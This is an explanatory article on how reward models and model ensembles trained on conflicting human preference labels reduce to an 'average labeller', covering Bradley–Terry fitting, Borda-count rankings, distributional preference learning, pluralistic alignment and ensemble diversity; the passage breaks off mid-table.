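# Averaging models trained on conflicting labels: the average labeller, ensemble diversity and the match with one person

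## What are conflicting labels, and why do they matter for alignment?

Many AI systems learn from human judgements. People mark a comment as offensive or harmless, or pick the better of two chatbot replies, and a model learns to predict what they would choose. These people are called annotators, or labellers, and each judgement is a label. Labels conflict when annotators answer differently about the same item, or similar ones, because their standards or tastes differ and not only because somebody made a mistake. A model that gives one answer per item cannot match all the conflicting labels.

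In MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 comparisons between chatbot replies, one prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One reply works through a numbered list of considerations in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on personal taste. The annotators disagreed about which reply they preferred. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the disagreement to verbosity. Some people want a long answer and others don't, and neither preference seems wrong.

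Four annotators judged each pair in MultiPref. Suppose three chose the short necklace reply. A hard label keeps one answer per item, usually the majority's, so the training data would record only that the short reply won. A soft label keeps the share of annotators who chose each answer, here 75% and 25%.

Two replies to the same prompt, plus a person's choice between them, form a preference pair. Developers use large collections of these pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and outputs a score. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, describe the usual recipe, the Bradley–Terry model. In it, the gap between two scores r fixes the probability that a person picks reply A over reply B:

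P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of about 1.1 gives 75%. Each reply has the same score for everybody. The developer then trains the chatbot to write replies that score highly, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If brevity raises the score, every user gets shorter replies, including users who agree with the fourth annotator.

Such splits are common. Zhang and colleagues counted diverging preferences in 39% of MultiPref pairs and in 24% of the pairs in HelpSteer2, a second dataset, where three to five people scored each reply. They left out pairs on which every annotator saw a tie or only a slight difference. More than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, technical level or a vague prompt. Errors in the replies contributed to 14% of the MultiPref disagreements and 24% of the HelpSteer2 ones. These percentages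 for causes are rough because identifying the cause of a disagreement takes judgement. When three of the researchers independently labelled the causes in fresh samples, their agreement was moderate (a Cohen's kappa just under 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

Researchers in natural language processing call legitimate disagreement of this kind human label variation, a term Barbara Plank introduced in 2022. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, trace how the field's attitude to it has changed. Early language systems did narrow tasks such as parsing, using data labelled by experts, and developers treated disagreement as error. Once crowds of ordinary people were labelling hate speech and sentiment, researchers began to use disagreement as a signal that could improve a model. Xu and colleagues want a third stage, in which variation is preserved as a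 *Selbstzweck*, an end in itself, because it reflects the plurality of human values. This is a moral position, and a reader can accept the second stage without accepting the third.

Annotators also disagree on tasks that once looked objective. Xu and colleagues cite an item in which 100 annotators judged whether the statement that technological advances generally come in waves implies that advances in electronics come in waves. Of these, 82 thought it did, 17 thought the question was open and one saw a contradiction. More labels would probably not settle the disagreement. According to the literature review in *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that disagreement on inference tasks persists as researchers collect more ratings, and that noise alone cannot explain it.

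### Why annotators disagree

Labellers may disagree because of careless mistakes, ambiguous items or different standards. These causes often occur together, but they call for different treatment.

A slip is a label that the annotator would not stand by, such as a misclick or a careless answer late in the day. *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of the field by Xu and Jurgens (2026), cites a finding that annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), the annotator whose labels served as the reference graded visibility in 232 images in May and again in August, and changed 54% of the exact labels. Most of the changes were small. Among the images that received a visibility grade both times, 94% moved by at most one grade. Some of the changes may reflect a drifting boundary between neighbouring grades rather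 than carelessness.

An ambiguous item leaves the answer open. One HelpSteer2 prompt tells the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database software. One reply describes what such a server is like, and the other imitates the server's command line. Both are based on sensible readings of the prompt. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of ambiguity. If the instructions are vague, the developer can rewrite them, but no instruction will help if the item itself lacks the necessary information. The developer then has to reprocess the data or drop the item.

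Annotators can also disagree because they apply different standards, even when they all understand the item and make no mistakes. One MultiPref prompt is a request for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One reply rejects the idea and the other lists some methods, and annotators disagree about which is better. For disagreements that rest on values, *Data Annotation as Measurement* again recommends clearer instructions or a refined set of labels. These changes can raise agreement, but they may do so by telling annotators whose standard to apply. In that case, the annotators' own views still differ, but the dataset no longer shows it.

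Any of the three could have produced the three-to-one vote on the necklace, and the soft label would be 75/25 in each case. All four annotators may prefer the short reply but pick the wrong one a quarter of the time, which makes three to one the most likely result, with a probability of about 42%. Three of them may have thought the asker wanted a quick opinion while one thought the asker wanted a buying guide, and all four would agree if the prompt made that clear. Or three may like short replies and one may like long ones.

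Asking again helps to separate these explanations. If slips caused the vote, the lone dissenter has only a one-in-four chance of dissenting a second time. If standards did, the same person dissents again. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, turn this idea into a statistical model:

label = true answer for the item + difficulty of the item + annotator's stable tendency + noise on that occasion

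In their illustration, two annotators each judge twice whether vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures. One answers "true" both times and the other "false" both times, so the variation is between people. On another claim, that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, one annotator answers "true" and then "false", so the variation is within one person.

Repetition can show that a difference between annotators is stable, but not that it is legitimate. The vitamin D question has a correct answer and the necklace question arguably doesn't, yet annotators can disagree just as consistently on both. Chew and colleagues therefore offer a second version of the model, in which the true answer may vary from person to person. A stable tendency counts as bias in the first version and as the person's own view in the second.

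Annotators' reasons help to separate error from real disagreement, up to a point. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 inference items, explain each label, and then check their own and one another's explanations. A label counted as variation if it had a valid explanation and as error otherwise. Errors were often hidden among what had looked like honest differences of opinion.

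Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, studied three annotators who marked the emotions in 1,677 passages of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. Two of them labelled well over 1,300 passages each and the third only 184, so a large part of the apparent disagreement was missing data. The researchers also found that vote shares preserve how often each label occurs but lose which annotator gave it and which labels that annotator tends to use together. A model could therefore reproduce every vote share in a dataset without representing any of the annotators.

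Xu and colleagues point out that annotators who all answer "no preference" are in agreement. But if a developer counts a tie as half a vote for each reply, a Bradley–Terry model that fits the data gives the two replies equal scores, just as it would if half the annotators strongly preferred one reply and half strongly preferred the other.

### What an ensemble is

One response to conflicting labels is to train several models, called members, and use them together as an ensemble. The simplest way to combine members is the uniform average, which weights their predictions equally. Ensemble diversity is how much members' predictions differ on the same items. Members can be small. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, attached 100 members, called heads, to one shared network of two billion parameters. Together, the heads added about 550,000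 parameters, or 0.03%.

Ensemble members can differ for several reasons, the first of which is chance. Training starts from random weights, and members with different starting weights can learn different rules that fit the training data about equally well. They then agree on items like those in the training set and disagree on others. Lee and colleagues strengthen this effect with prior networks, which are random networks that training never changes. Each member's output is the sum of a trainable part and a prior network's output. The trainable part learns to compensate for the prior network where that is needed to fit the data, and the randomness remains elsewhere.

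A developer can also train each ensemble member on a different sample of the data, so that each one learns the chance patterns in its sample. Alternatively, each member can correspond to one person. Xu and Jurgens describe a family of models with a shared network and one head per annotator, where each head learns only from that annotator's labels.

Only this last method links members to people by design. With random starting points or random samples, every member learns from the pooled labels, and nothing guarantees that the members will differ in the ways the annotators do. They might, if the pooled labels are consistent with several rules and some of those rules are close to what particular people think. A developer could then use a few labels from one person to give more weight to the members that fit those labels, without retraining. Lee and colleagues propose this approach, called reweighting.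 But the members could equally well differ in ways that no person cares about, and then reweighting would not help.

### Pluralistic alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values. Pluralistic alignment aims for systems that serve people whose values differ. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) argues that standard learning from human feedback fits models to an "average" preference and treats the rest as noise, and it defines three alternatives. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates all three with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In its invented example, 50% of people want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions and 20% want no change.

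*Overton pluralism* means showing the whole range of reasonable answers, so the model would set out all three positions. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. Somebody has to decide which answers count as reasonable, and a careless choice produces false balance.

A model has *steerable pluralism* if it can faithfully adopt a perspective that someone specifies. If told to prioritize access for people with limited mobility, it would answer the street question on that basis. Someone must decide which perspectives to allow, and specifying a perspective by a broad label, such as a nationality, can lead to stereotyped answers.

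*Distributional pluralism* means giving each answer as often as a chosen population gives it, so the model would favour broad expansion half the time. This suits simulated surveys, but it also reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, and its answers depend on which population is chosen.

Distributional pluralism concerns whether one model, or the uniform average of an ensemble, reproduces the true split among annotators. Whether an ensemble contains a good match for a particular person, and whether a few labels are enough to identify it, is closer to steerable pluralism, with an individual in place of a named perspective. Wu and Bodhwani would call that personalisation, which they treat as related to pluralistic alignment but separate from it, because predicting one user well is not evidence that a system represents a population. Overton pluralism applies when a system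 keeps several answers and shows them all instead of choosing one. A developer has to choose among these three forms before judging whether the average is the right target.

A model can match a population's overall preferences and still be wrong about each group within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, in which 80% and 20% of people prefer option A. A model that reverses the two figures still matches the overall 50/50 split, but its figure for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

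### What "held out" can mean

Researchers test a model on data held out of training. If they know which person gave each label, they can hold out either items or people, and results from one kind of test do not carry over to the other.

The easiest case is predicting how an annotator will label new texts when the model has already learned from that person's labels. Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025) test this in *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, on data from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Their model uses a commenter's other comments to help predict how that person will judge a new post.

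A harder case is a new annotator who supplies a few labels. None of this person's labels were available in training, but the developer may use a few afterwards to choose or weight ensemble members, then test on the rest. Bose and colleagues do this with a reward model that outputs several basic scores, which they keep fixed while learning only how to weight them for each new user. The number of labels used varies widely. In one experiment in *One Adapts to Any* (2026), on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, each unseen user contributes 50 labelled pairs, while Lee and colleagues aim to adapt with one to five.

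The hardest case is a new annotator with no labels, when the model has only the item and perhaps some facts about the person. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) compared this case with the easiest one, in which the model has already trained on the annotator's labels. They used labels from 2,614 annotators on five tasks, such as rating politeness and offensiveness. Adding an identification number to the input markedly improved predictions for known annotators but brought no real gain for new ones, which is unsurprising because their numbers never appeared in training. Age, gender, race and education barely helped with new annotators either.

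In their controlled test, Lee and colleagues hold a labeller out of training and report maximum agreement as their main measure. This is the share of items on which the best-matching member of the ensemble agrees with that labeller. Identifying that member requires the labeller's answers, so maximum agreement is an upper limit on what a developer could achieve by picking a single member for that person. A few labels may or may not be enough to find the best-matching member.

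## What does one model trained on everyone's labels learn?

Developers usually pool their annotators' labels, drop the names and train a single model on the result. The training data may then contain the same item twice, once labelled "yes" and once labelled "no", but the model has to make the same prediction both times. The best prediction depends on the loss, the penalty that training minimises.

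### The average labeller

Suppose a share s of annotators say yes to an item, and the model gives "yes" a probability of q. Under log loss, the usual choice, the penalty is −ln q for each yes label and −ln(1 − q) for each no label. The average penalty is

L(q) = −s ln q − (1 − s) ln(1 − q)

Its slope is (q − s) / (q(1 − q)), which is negative when q is below s and positive when q is above it, so the penalty is lowest at q = s. With squared loss, the average penalty is s(1 − q)² + (1 − s)q². Its slope is 2(q − s), so the minimum is again at q = s.

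If 7 of 10 annotators say yes, a prediction of 70% has an average log loss of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for a prediction of 50% and 0.76 for 90%. A prediction of 100% has an infinite loss because three annotators said no.

So the best prediction for each item is the share of annotators who say yes, and the average labeller is the imaginary annotator who answers every item that way. No actual person answers "70% yes", and even rounding each share to yes or no may not match any real annotator's answers. Suppose three annotators each flag two of three comments as offensive, and each leaves a different one unflagged. Every comment gets two votes out of three, so the rounded average labeller flags all three, which none of the annotators did.

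With absolute error, the model instead learns the majority's answer. In the 7-of-10 case, the average penalty is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, which falls until q reaches 1. Hard labels also lead to the majority's answer under all three losses, because the minority's votes are discarded before training starts. For ratings on a scale, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that squared loss leads to the mean. If half the annotators rate a reply 1 and half rate it 5, the model predicts 3.

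### A divided population or a hesitant one

Solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the reward gap gives the value that best fits a pair on which a share p of annotators prefer reply A:

r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

For 7 out of 10, that is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

Seven of these ten people might always pick A while three always pick B, or all ten might be hesitant and each pick A 70% of the time. In both cases, seven labels in ten favour A on average, and the fitted gap is 0.85. More labels would only make the 70% estimate more precise. The model can't distinguish a divided population from a hesitant one because the training data look the same. Asking the same people again would reveal the difference, but only if the developer records who gave each answer.

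Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, set up the general case, in which each annotator has their own rewards and follows their own Bradley–Terry model. The pooled share is then the average of the individual probabilities. This gives strong preferences less weight than averaging the reward gaps would, because no probability can exceed 100%. Suppose one person has a reward gap of 4 in favour of A and another has a gap of 1 in favour of B, so that the average gap is 1.5 in favour of A. Their chances of picking A are 98% and 27%, which average to 63%, so the pooled model learns a gap of only 0.51.

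Bradley–Terry can also describe a population in which everyone is decisive, and Lee and colleagues use this reading to motivate their ensemble. Each person adds a private bias ε to the reward of each reply and picks whichever total is higher:

P(A over B) = P(r_A + ε_A > r_B + ε_B)

The biases follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The difference between two of them follows a logistic distribution, which gives exactly the Bradley–Terry formula. With a gap of 0.85, a person picks B only if their bias towards B exceeds their bias towards A by more than 0.85, which is true of 30% of people. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) gives the same account and adds that Gaussian biases lead to a similar formula, the Thurstone–Mosteller model.

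If annotators are decisive, a single ensemble member could in principle imitate one of them. But the formula isn't evidence that they are, because it fits equally well if one person's biases change from moment to moment. Its standard form also assumes that biases are independent across replies, so someone who preferred the short reply about the necklace would be no more likely than anyone else to prefer short replies elsewhere. Real tastes are probably more consistent than that, but pooled vote shares don't show this. Lee and colleagues don't claim that their heads behave like Gumbel biases.

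Vote shares can also leave the underlying rewards ambiguous in ways that more data of the same kind can't resolve. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) lets the amount of noise vary from prompt to prompt, so comparisons determine only the reward gap divided by the noise. A 70% share could come from a large gap on a prompt that people label erratically or a small gap on one they label consistently. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) allows for inattentive annotators who fall back on default answers. With suitable defaults, any set of rewards can then reproduce the observed shares.

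### When one score per reply cannot fit the votes

The derivation of the average labeller allows a separate prediction for every pair of replies. A reward model is more constrained, because it gives each reply one score and predicts each comparison from the difference between two scores. If it scores A 1 point above B and B 1 point above C, it must score A 2 points above C, regardless of how the annotators compare A and C.

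In an example from Dong and colleagues, two-thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Three people with the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B would produce these shares. To match them, A's reward would have to exceed B's by ln 2, or 0.69, and B's would have to exceed C's, and C's exceed A's, by the same amount. But the three differences, A minus B, B minus C and C minus A, always add up to zero. The best-fitting single reward therefore gives all three replies the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

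Dong and colleagues split a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. One comes from features too coarse to distinguish replies that people tell apart, and the other from vote shares that no single score can fit. Richer features reduce the first part but can increase the second, because they expose more of the conflicts. In experiments on synthetic data and on preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot replies, the total avoidable loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of features, so a bigger model won't necessarily come closer to the average labeller.

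### The Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled preference learning ranks options by their Borda count, even when one score can't fit all the shares. Under this voting rule, an option earns a point each time a voter ranks it above another option.

Suppose three people rank three replies A, B, C, and two people rank them B, C, A. A Borda count gives a reply two points for each first place and one for each second place, so A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2. B wins, although A beats both B and C by three votes to two. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that a Borda count can fail to pick an option that wins every head-to-head contest.

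A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes, with equally many comparisons of each pair, gives scores of about 1.55 to B, 1.24 to A and 0 to C. Its predictions look like this:

| Pair | Share of annotators | Model's prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

All three predictions are wrong, and the first is on the wrong side of 50%, but each reply's predictions add up to the right total. A's two predictions add up to 120%, as do its two actual shares, and B's add up to 140% in both cases. The proof depends on these totals matching. At the best fit, the slope of the loss with respect to each score is zero. That slope is the reply's predicted wins minus its actual wins, so the two are equal. A reply with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it must also have more actual wins. The scores therefore rank replies in the same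 order as a Borda count, which counts each reply's wins against all the alternatives.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model free to give each option any score. It also needs a best fit to exist, which a small penalty on large scores guarantees. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) restates the result without the penalty. The result depends on uniform sampling. In the example, if annotators compared A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, A would get the highest score instead of B. Real preference data are far from meeting these assumptions, because a chatbot can write endlessly many replies and annotators see only a few of them. The Borda count is therefore best treated as a guide to the direction of a deployed reward model's errors, not as an exact description of the model.

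The choice of alternatives also affects the ranking. Without C, the model would put A ahead of B by 0.41. Every voter ranks C directly behind B, like an inferior copy, and including C lifts B into first place. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) study copies on Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes. Earlier work found that copies can distort such rankings when voters' preferences differ. Hays and colleagues prove that a company can gain from submitting copies even when all voters share the same preferences, because each copy is another chance at a lucky score.

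Borda counts also ignore how much people care, except where it affects their rankings. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well-off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The minority loses much more from this than the majority gains. Whether a voting rule should give extra weight to strong preferences is a question of fairness, but a developer who wanted to do so couldn't, in general, learn the strength of people's preferences from comparisons. Suppose everyone values reply A at 0. If half the people value B at 3 and the other half value it at −1, B is better on average. If the values are 1 and −3, B is worse on average. Half the people prefer B in both cases, so comparisons between A and B can't distinguish them.

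If individual deviations from the average utility are independent and have the same distribution for every option, then under mild conditions the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average utility. That assumption would be reasonable for random slips, but it fails for the Pell Grant, where opinions vary much more about one option than about the others. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Yang, 2025) measures the worst case as the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a trained chatbot delivers. For standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, this ratio can grow exponentially with how sharply users' choices depend on utility, or have no upper limit, depending on how the developer samples the comparison pairs.

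### Predicting a spread of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a label but that the model can't see, including who gave it. Their remedy, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of rewards for each reply instead of one number. In one version the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability of preferring A is

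P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version outputs a probability for each of several fixed reward levels. The spread is meant to reflect hidden context rather than a shortage of data, so it should remain even with unlimited labels. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that ordinary Bradley–Terry is a special case of such models, in which the difference between two rewards follows a logistic distribution centred on the gap between two fixed scores.

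The researchers tried the method on HH-RLHF, a dataset where half the labels record which reply is more helpful and half record which is more harmless. The conflict comes from two sets of instructions rather than two kinds of people, and the model isn't given information about which instructions applied. In models trained on only one half, the text of the replies accounted for 89% (helpful) or 77% (harmless) of the variation in predicted reward. With both halves together, the figure dropped to 53%, so the method detected the conflict without that information.

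They then used prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful reply above the safe one 25% of the time. Predicting a spread raised this to 31% or 32%, depending on the version. But when the researchers judged each reply by the bottom 1% of its predicted range, the rate fell to 13% for the version with fixed reward levels. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary model. Using the low end of the range helped because a reply that is helpful but harmful has a high average and a very low bottom end.

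A wide spread indicates that something hidden affects the labels, but not what it is. Siththaranjan and colleagues also count random noise in a person's labels as hidden context, so a wide spread can occur when people are hesitant as well as when they disagree with each other.

Yes/no comparisons also can't determine the scale of the means or the standard deviations, because doubling all of them leaves every probability unchanged, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. They prove that two further labels per reply are enough, each recording whether the reply is better than a fixed threshold. With thresholds at 0 and 1, if 84% of judgements place a reply above the lower threshold and 50% place it above the upper one, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If the figures are 69% and 50%, the mean is still 1 but the standard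 deviation is 2.

Fang and colleagues trained three-billion-parameter reward models on MultiPref and measured their accuracy on RewardBench, a standard benchmark. Bradley–Terry scored 72%, a plain mean-and-spread model 73%, and models with the extra threshold labels between 78% and 82%. The threshold labels came from other AI systems, not from the annotators who disagreed. Some of the improvement may therefore come from those stronger systems' ability to recognise good replies, and higher accuracy doesn't show that the predicted spread matches the spread of human opinion.

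Even a correct spread wouldn't show what people disagree about. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) studies a Bradley–Terry model with several objectives behind each choice, such as brevity and thoroughness. The model's predictions depend only on the difference in overall utility and the standard deviation of that difference. With three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the same comparisons equally well.

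### What reward models did with contested pairs

The theory suggests that a reward model trained on every vote should at least predict smaller reward gaps for contested pairs than for agreed ones. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2024 and found that it didn't. They trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B, a small language model, on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Some learned from the majority's label for each pair, and others from all the labels, with each annotator's vote as a separate training example. The researchers also trained models to predict HelpSteer2's one-to-five ratings directly.

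On 500 held-out pairs from each dataset, the models favoured one reply about as decisively when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, even after training on all labels. When one contested pair and one agreed pair were picked at random, Bradley–Terry models trained on all labels gave the contested pair the smaller reward gap 44% of the time on MultiPref and 49% on HelpSteer2, where guessing would give 50%. Zhang and colleagues found much the same when they used a language model as the judge. It named a winner in 74% of the contested MultiPref pairs and 73% of the agreed ones.

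Other figures from the study suggest that this result doesn't contradict the derivation. On MultiPref pairs where nobody rejected the majority's choice, models gave their preferred reply an average probability of 79% after training on majority labels and 67% after training on all labels. On pairs that most annotators called a tie, the averages were 66% and 58%. Training on all the votes did pull predictions towards 50%, as the derivation implies. But it also did so on agreed pairs, where the true share was presumably much higher than 67%, so the models had learned that people often disagree but not which pairs they disagree on.

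That is a plausible result for held-out pairs. The derivation gives the best prediction for an item whose vote share the model can learn. For a new pair, the model has only the text, so its best prediction is the average share among pairs that look similar. If an agreed pair and a contested pair look alike, the model gives them the same prediction. It may be hard to learn the difference from so few votes per pair.

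Zhang and colleagues' measure of decisiveness probably exaggerated the problem too. They recorded the probability of whichever reply the model scored higher, which can never be below 50%. Suppose annotators split evenly on two pairs, and the model gives the first reply a 35% chance of being preferred in one pair and 65% in the other. Its predictions average 50%, which is correct, but this measure records 65% confidence for both pairs. Some contested pairs also have a majority. If the vote is three to one, the average labeller would give the majority's choice 75%.

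Zhang and colleagues had more success with models that predict a spread. MultiPref's annotators also said whether they preferred a reply slightly or significantly, and the researchers assigned each answer a fixed range of reward differences: below 0.5 for a tie, from 0.5 to 1.5 for a slight preference, and above 1.5 for a significant one. These fixed boundaries partly serve the same purpose as Fang and colleagues' thresholds, since doubling every mean and standard deviation would now change the predictions. On the measure where guessing gives 50%, this model reached 62% on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, and it was as accurate as Bradley–Terry at predicting which reply people chose. A model that predicted the whole distribution of HelpSteer2's ratings reached 65%. The earlier method of Siththaranjan and colleagues reached 55% and 57%, and was much less accurate at predicting people's choices.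 All of these are improvements, but none would reliably identify contested pairs.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses several reward functions to try to reproduce vote shares rather than treat them as noise. Fang and colleagues found that soft labels produce smaller gaps than majority labels with a single Bradley–Terry reward. Soft labels had a mixed effect on the quality of the probabilities. For models trained on MultiPref, they reduced the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities from 0.295 to 0.236 on one benchmark, PPE-P, but raised it from 0.194 to 0.209 on RewardBench. Zhang and colleagues also saw smaller gaps overall when they trained on all labels. Showing that a single reward can represent disagreement would require the gaps to shrink more on contested pairs than on agreed ones, and a comparison of soft with hard labels across a whole dataset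 can't establish that.

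## Why does averaging an ensemble's predictions smooth over disagreement?

Unlike a single model, an ensemble could represent several people at once, because its members can make different predictions for the same item. But averaging those predictions usually brings the result close to the average labeller again, whatever made the members differ.

Suppose every member learns from the same pooled labels, and 7 of 10 annotators say yes to an item. The best prediction for each member is 70%. Limited data and random starting weights cause errors, so five members might predict 62%, 66%, 71%, 74% and 77%. These errors cancel out in the average, which is 70%, so the ensemble estimates the average labeller better than most of its members do.

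Now suppose there are ten members, each trained on one annotator's labels and able to copy that person perfectly. Seven members predict 100% and three predict 0%. The members disagree as much as the people do, yet their average is still 70%, and rounding it to yes or no gives the majority's answer. Averaging discards each annotator's individual answer, which the separate members preserved. A uniform average of these personal models counts each annotator equally, while training on pooled labels gives more influence to annotators who label more items.

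Lee and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their synthetic test with conflicting labellers. The ensemble's average matched the average labeller, while individual heads learned distinct boundaries.

### How the members' spread affects the average's error

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived a formula that relates an average's error to the differences between members. Let y be a person's answer to an item (1 for yes, 0 for no), f_k the prediction of member k, and f̄ the average prediction. Each member's error has two parts:

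f_k − y = (f_k − f̄) + (f̄ − y)

Square both sides and average over the members. The cross term is 2(f̄ − y) times the average of f_k − f̄, which is zero because deviations from a mean cancel out. Rearranging the rest gives

(f̄ − y)² = average of (f_k − y)² − average of (f_k − f̄)²

The average's squared error therefore equals the members' mean squared error minus their spread. The spread can't be negative, so the average's squared error is never larger than the members' mean squared error. The formula also holds for weighted averages, as long as no weight is negative and the weights add up to one.

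Suppose three members predict 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, so that their average is 0.633. Rounded to three decimals, the errors for two people who disagree are:

| | Person who says yes | Person who says no |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members' squared errors | 0.01, 0.01, 0.81 | 0.81, 0.81, 0.01 |
| Mean of those errors | 0.277 | 0.543 |
| Spread | 0.142 | 0.142 |
| Average's squared error | 0.134 | 0.401 |

The spread is the same in both columns because its formula doesn't contain y. Krogh and Vedelsby valued this because a developer can measure the spread on items nobody has labelled. When labels conflict, the equal spread also means that averaging gives both people the same improvement over a randomly chosen member. But the person who says no would do far better with the third member alone, whose error is 0.01.

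In the formula, more spread reduces the average's error if the members' mean error stays the same, but the mean error can rise with the spread. If the predictions change to 1, 0.9 and 0, the average is still 0.633. The spread rises from 0.142 to 0.202, but the mean error for the person who says yes rises by the same amount, from 0.277 to 0.337, so the average's error remains 0.134.

The left side of the formula depends only on the average prediction and the person's answer, so if the average stays fixed, extra diversity doesn't change its match with anyone. Diversity helps the average match a person only if it moves the average towards that person's answer, and on a yes/no item this moves it away from everyone who answered the other way. Extra diversity can still improve the best member's match with a person. In the example, the third member's prediction went from 0.1 to 0, so it now matches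 the person who says no perfectly.

### One true answer or several

Averaging works best when an item has one correct answer and the members make independent errors. If each member's prediction is off by a random amount with variance v and no overall bias, the average of N members has variance v/N. Ten members therefore cut the expected squared error by 90%. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance is

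ρv + (1 − ρ)v/N

This never falls below ρv, however many members the developer adds. When ρ is 1, the members all make the same error, and since a million identical networks contain no more information than one, as Krogh and Vedelsby note, averaging does not reduce the error.

Even with one correct answer, more diversity isn't always better, because the methods that make members differ can also make them less accurate. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five networks on 200 examples, withholding a different 40 from each. This should make the networks more diverse, but each had less to learn from, and averaging them gave no lower error than when nothing was withheld. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, compared ensembles of small and larger networks on handwritten digits. The small networks were more diverse, but the ensemble of larger ones did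 better because each network was stronger.

*NeuroTrails* (2025) examines this trade-off by varying how much of the network is shared in an ensemble of three heads that sort photographs into 100 categories. When the heads shared all but the last 2 of 12 blocks, they gave conflicting answers on 2.9% of test images, and their average was right 80.9% of the time. Accuracy peaked at 83.8%, with conflicts on 14.6% of images. When the heads shared nothing, conflicts rose to 16.0% and accuracy fell to 83.6%. For one picture of a chair, the heads of the most accurate version predicted "couch", "chair" and "chair", and their average was correct. The heads of the most diverse version predicted "chair", "bed" and "table", and their average was "bed".

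These results are good evidence that too little diversity hurts an average, but weak evidence that too much does. Accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points at the end, and it also dipped by 0.1 points between two of the less diverse settings. The researchers acknowledge that something other than conflicting predictions could explain the final drop.

When an item has several valid answers, a member's disagreement with one person may not be random error, because the member may be a good model of somebody else. In the earlier example of ten perfect copies of annotators, picking a member at random for a randomly chosen person gives an expected squared error of 0.42. Using the average halves this to 0.21, and using the right member reduces it to zero. The average is therefore a sensible default when the developer knows nothing about the user, but it discards much of the information in the ensemble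 if the developer can learn something about them. Similarly, Lee and colleagues expect averaging to help when the training data specify the task well, and to dilute useful differences when members have learned different valid interpretations.

Whether a dataset has one answer per item or several is partly an empirical question. In a case study, Chew and colleagues found that label disagreement came largely from annotators' stable tendencies rather than random noise, and that some pairs of annotators consistently agreed while others consistently disagreed. In such a dataset, adding ensemble members would make the estimate of the average labeller more precise without bringing that estimate closer to any particular annotator.

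### What an average of one half can hide

An average also conceals whether the members disagree or are all unsure. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with three members' predictions on five items:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Member A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Member B | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Member C | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Average | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

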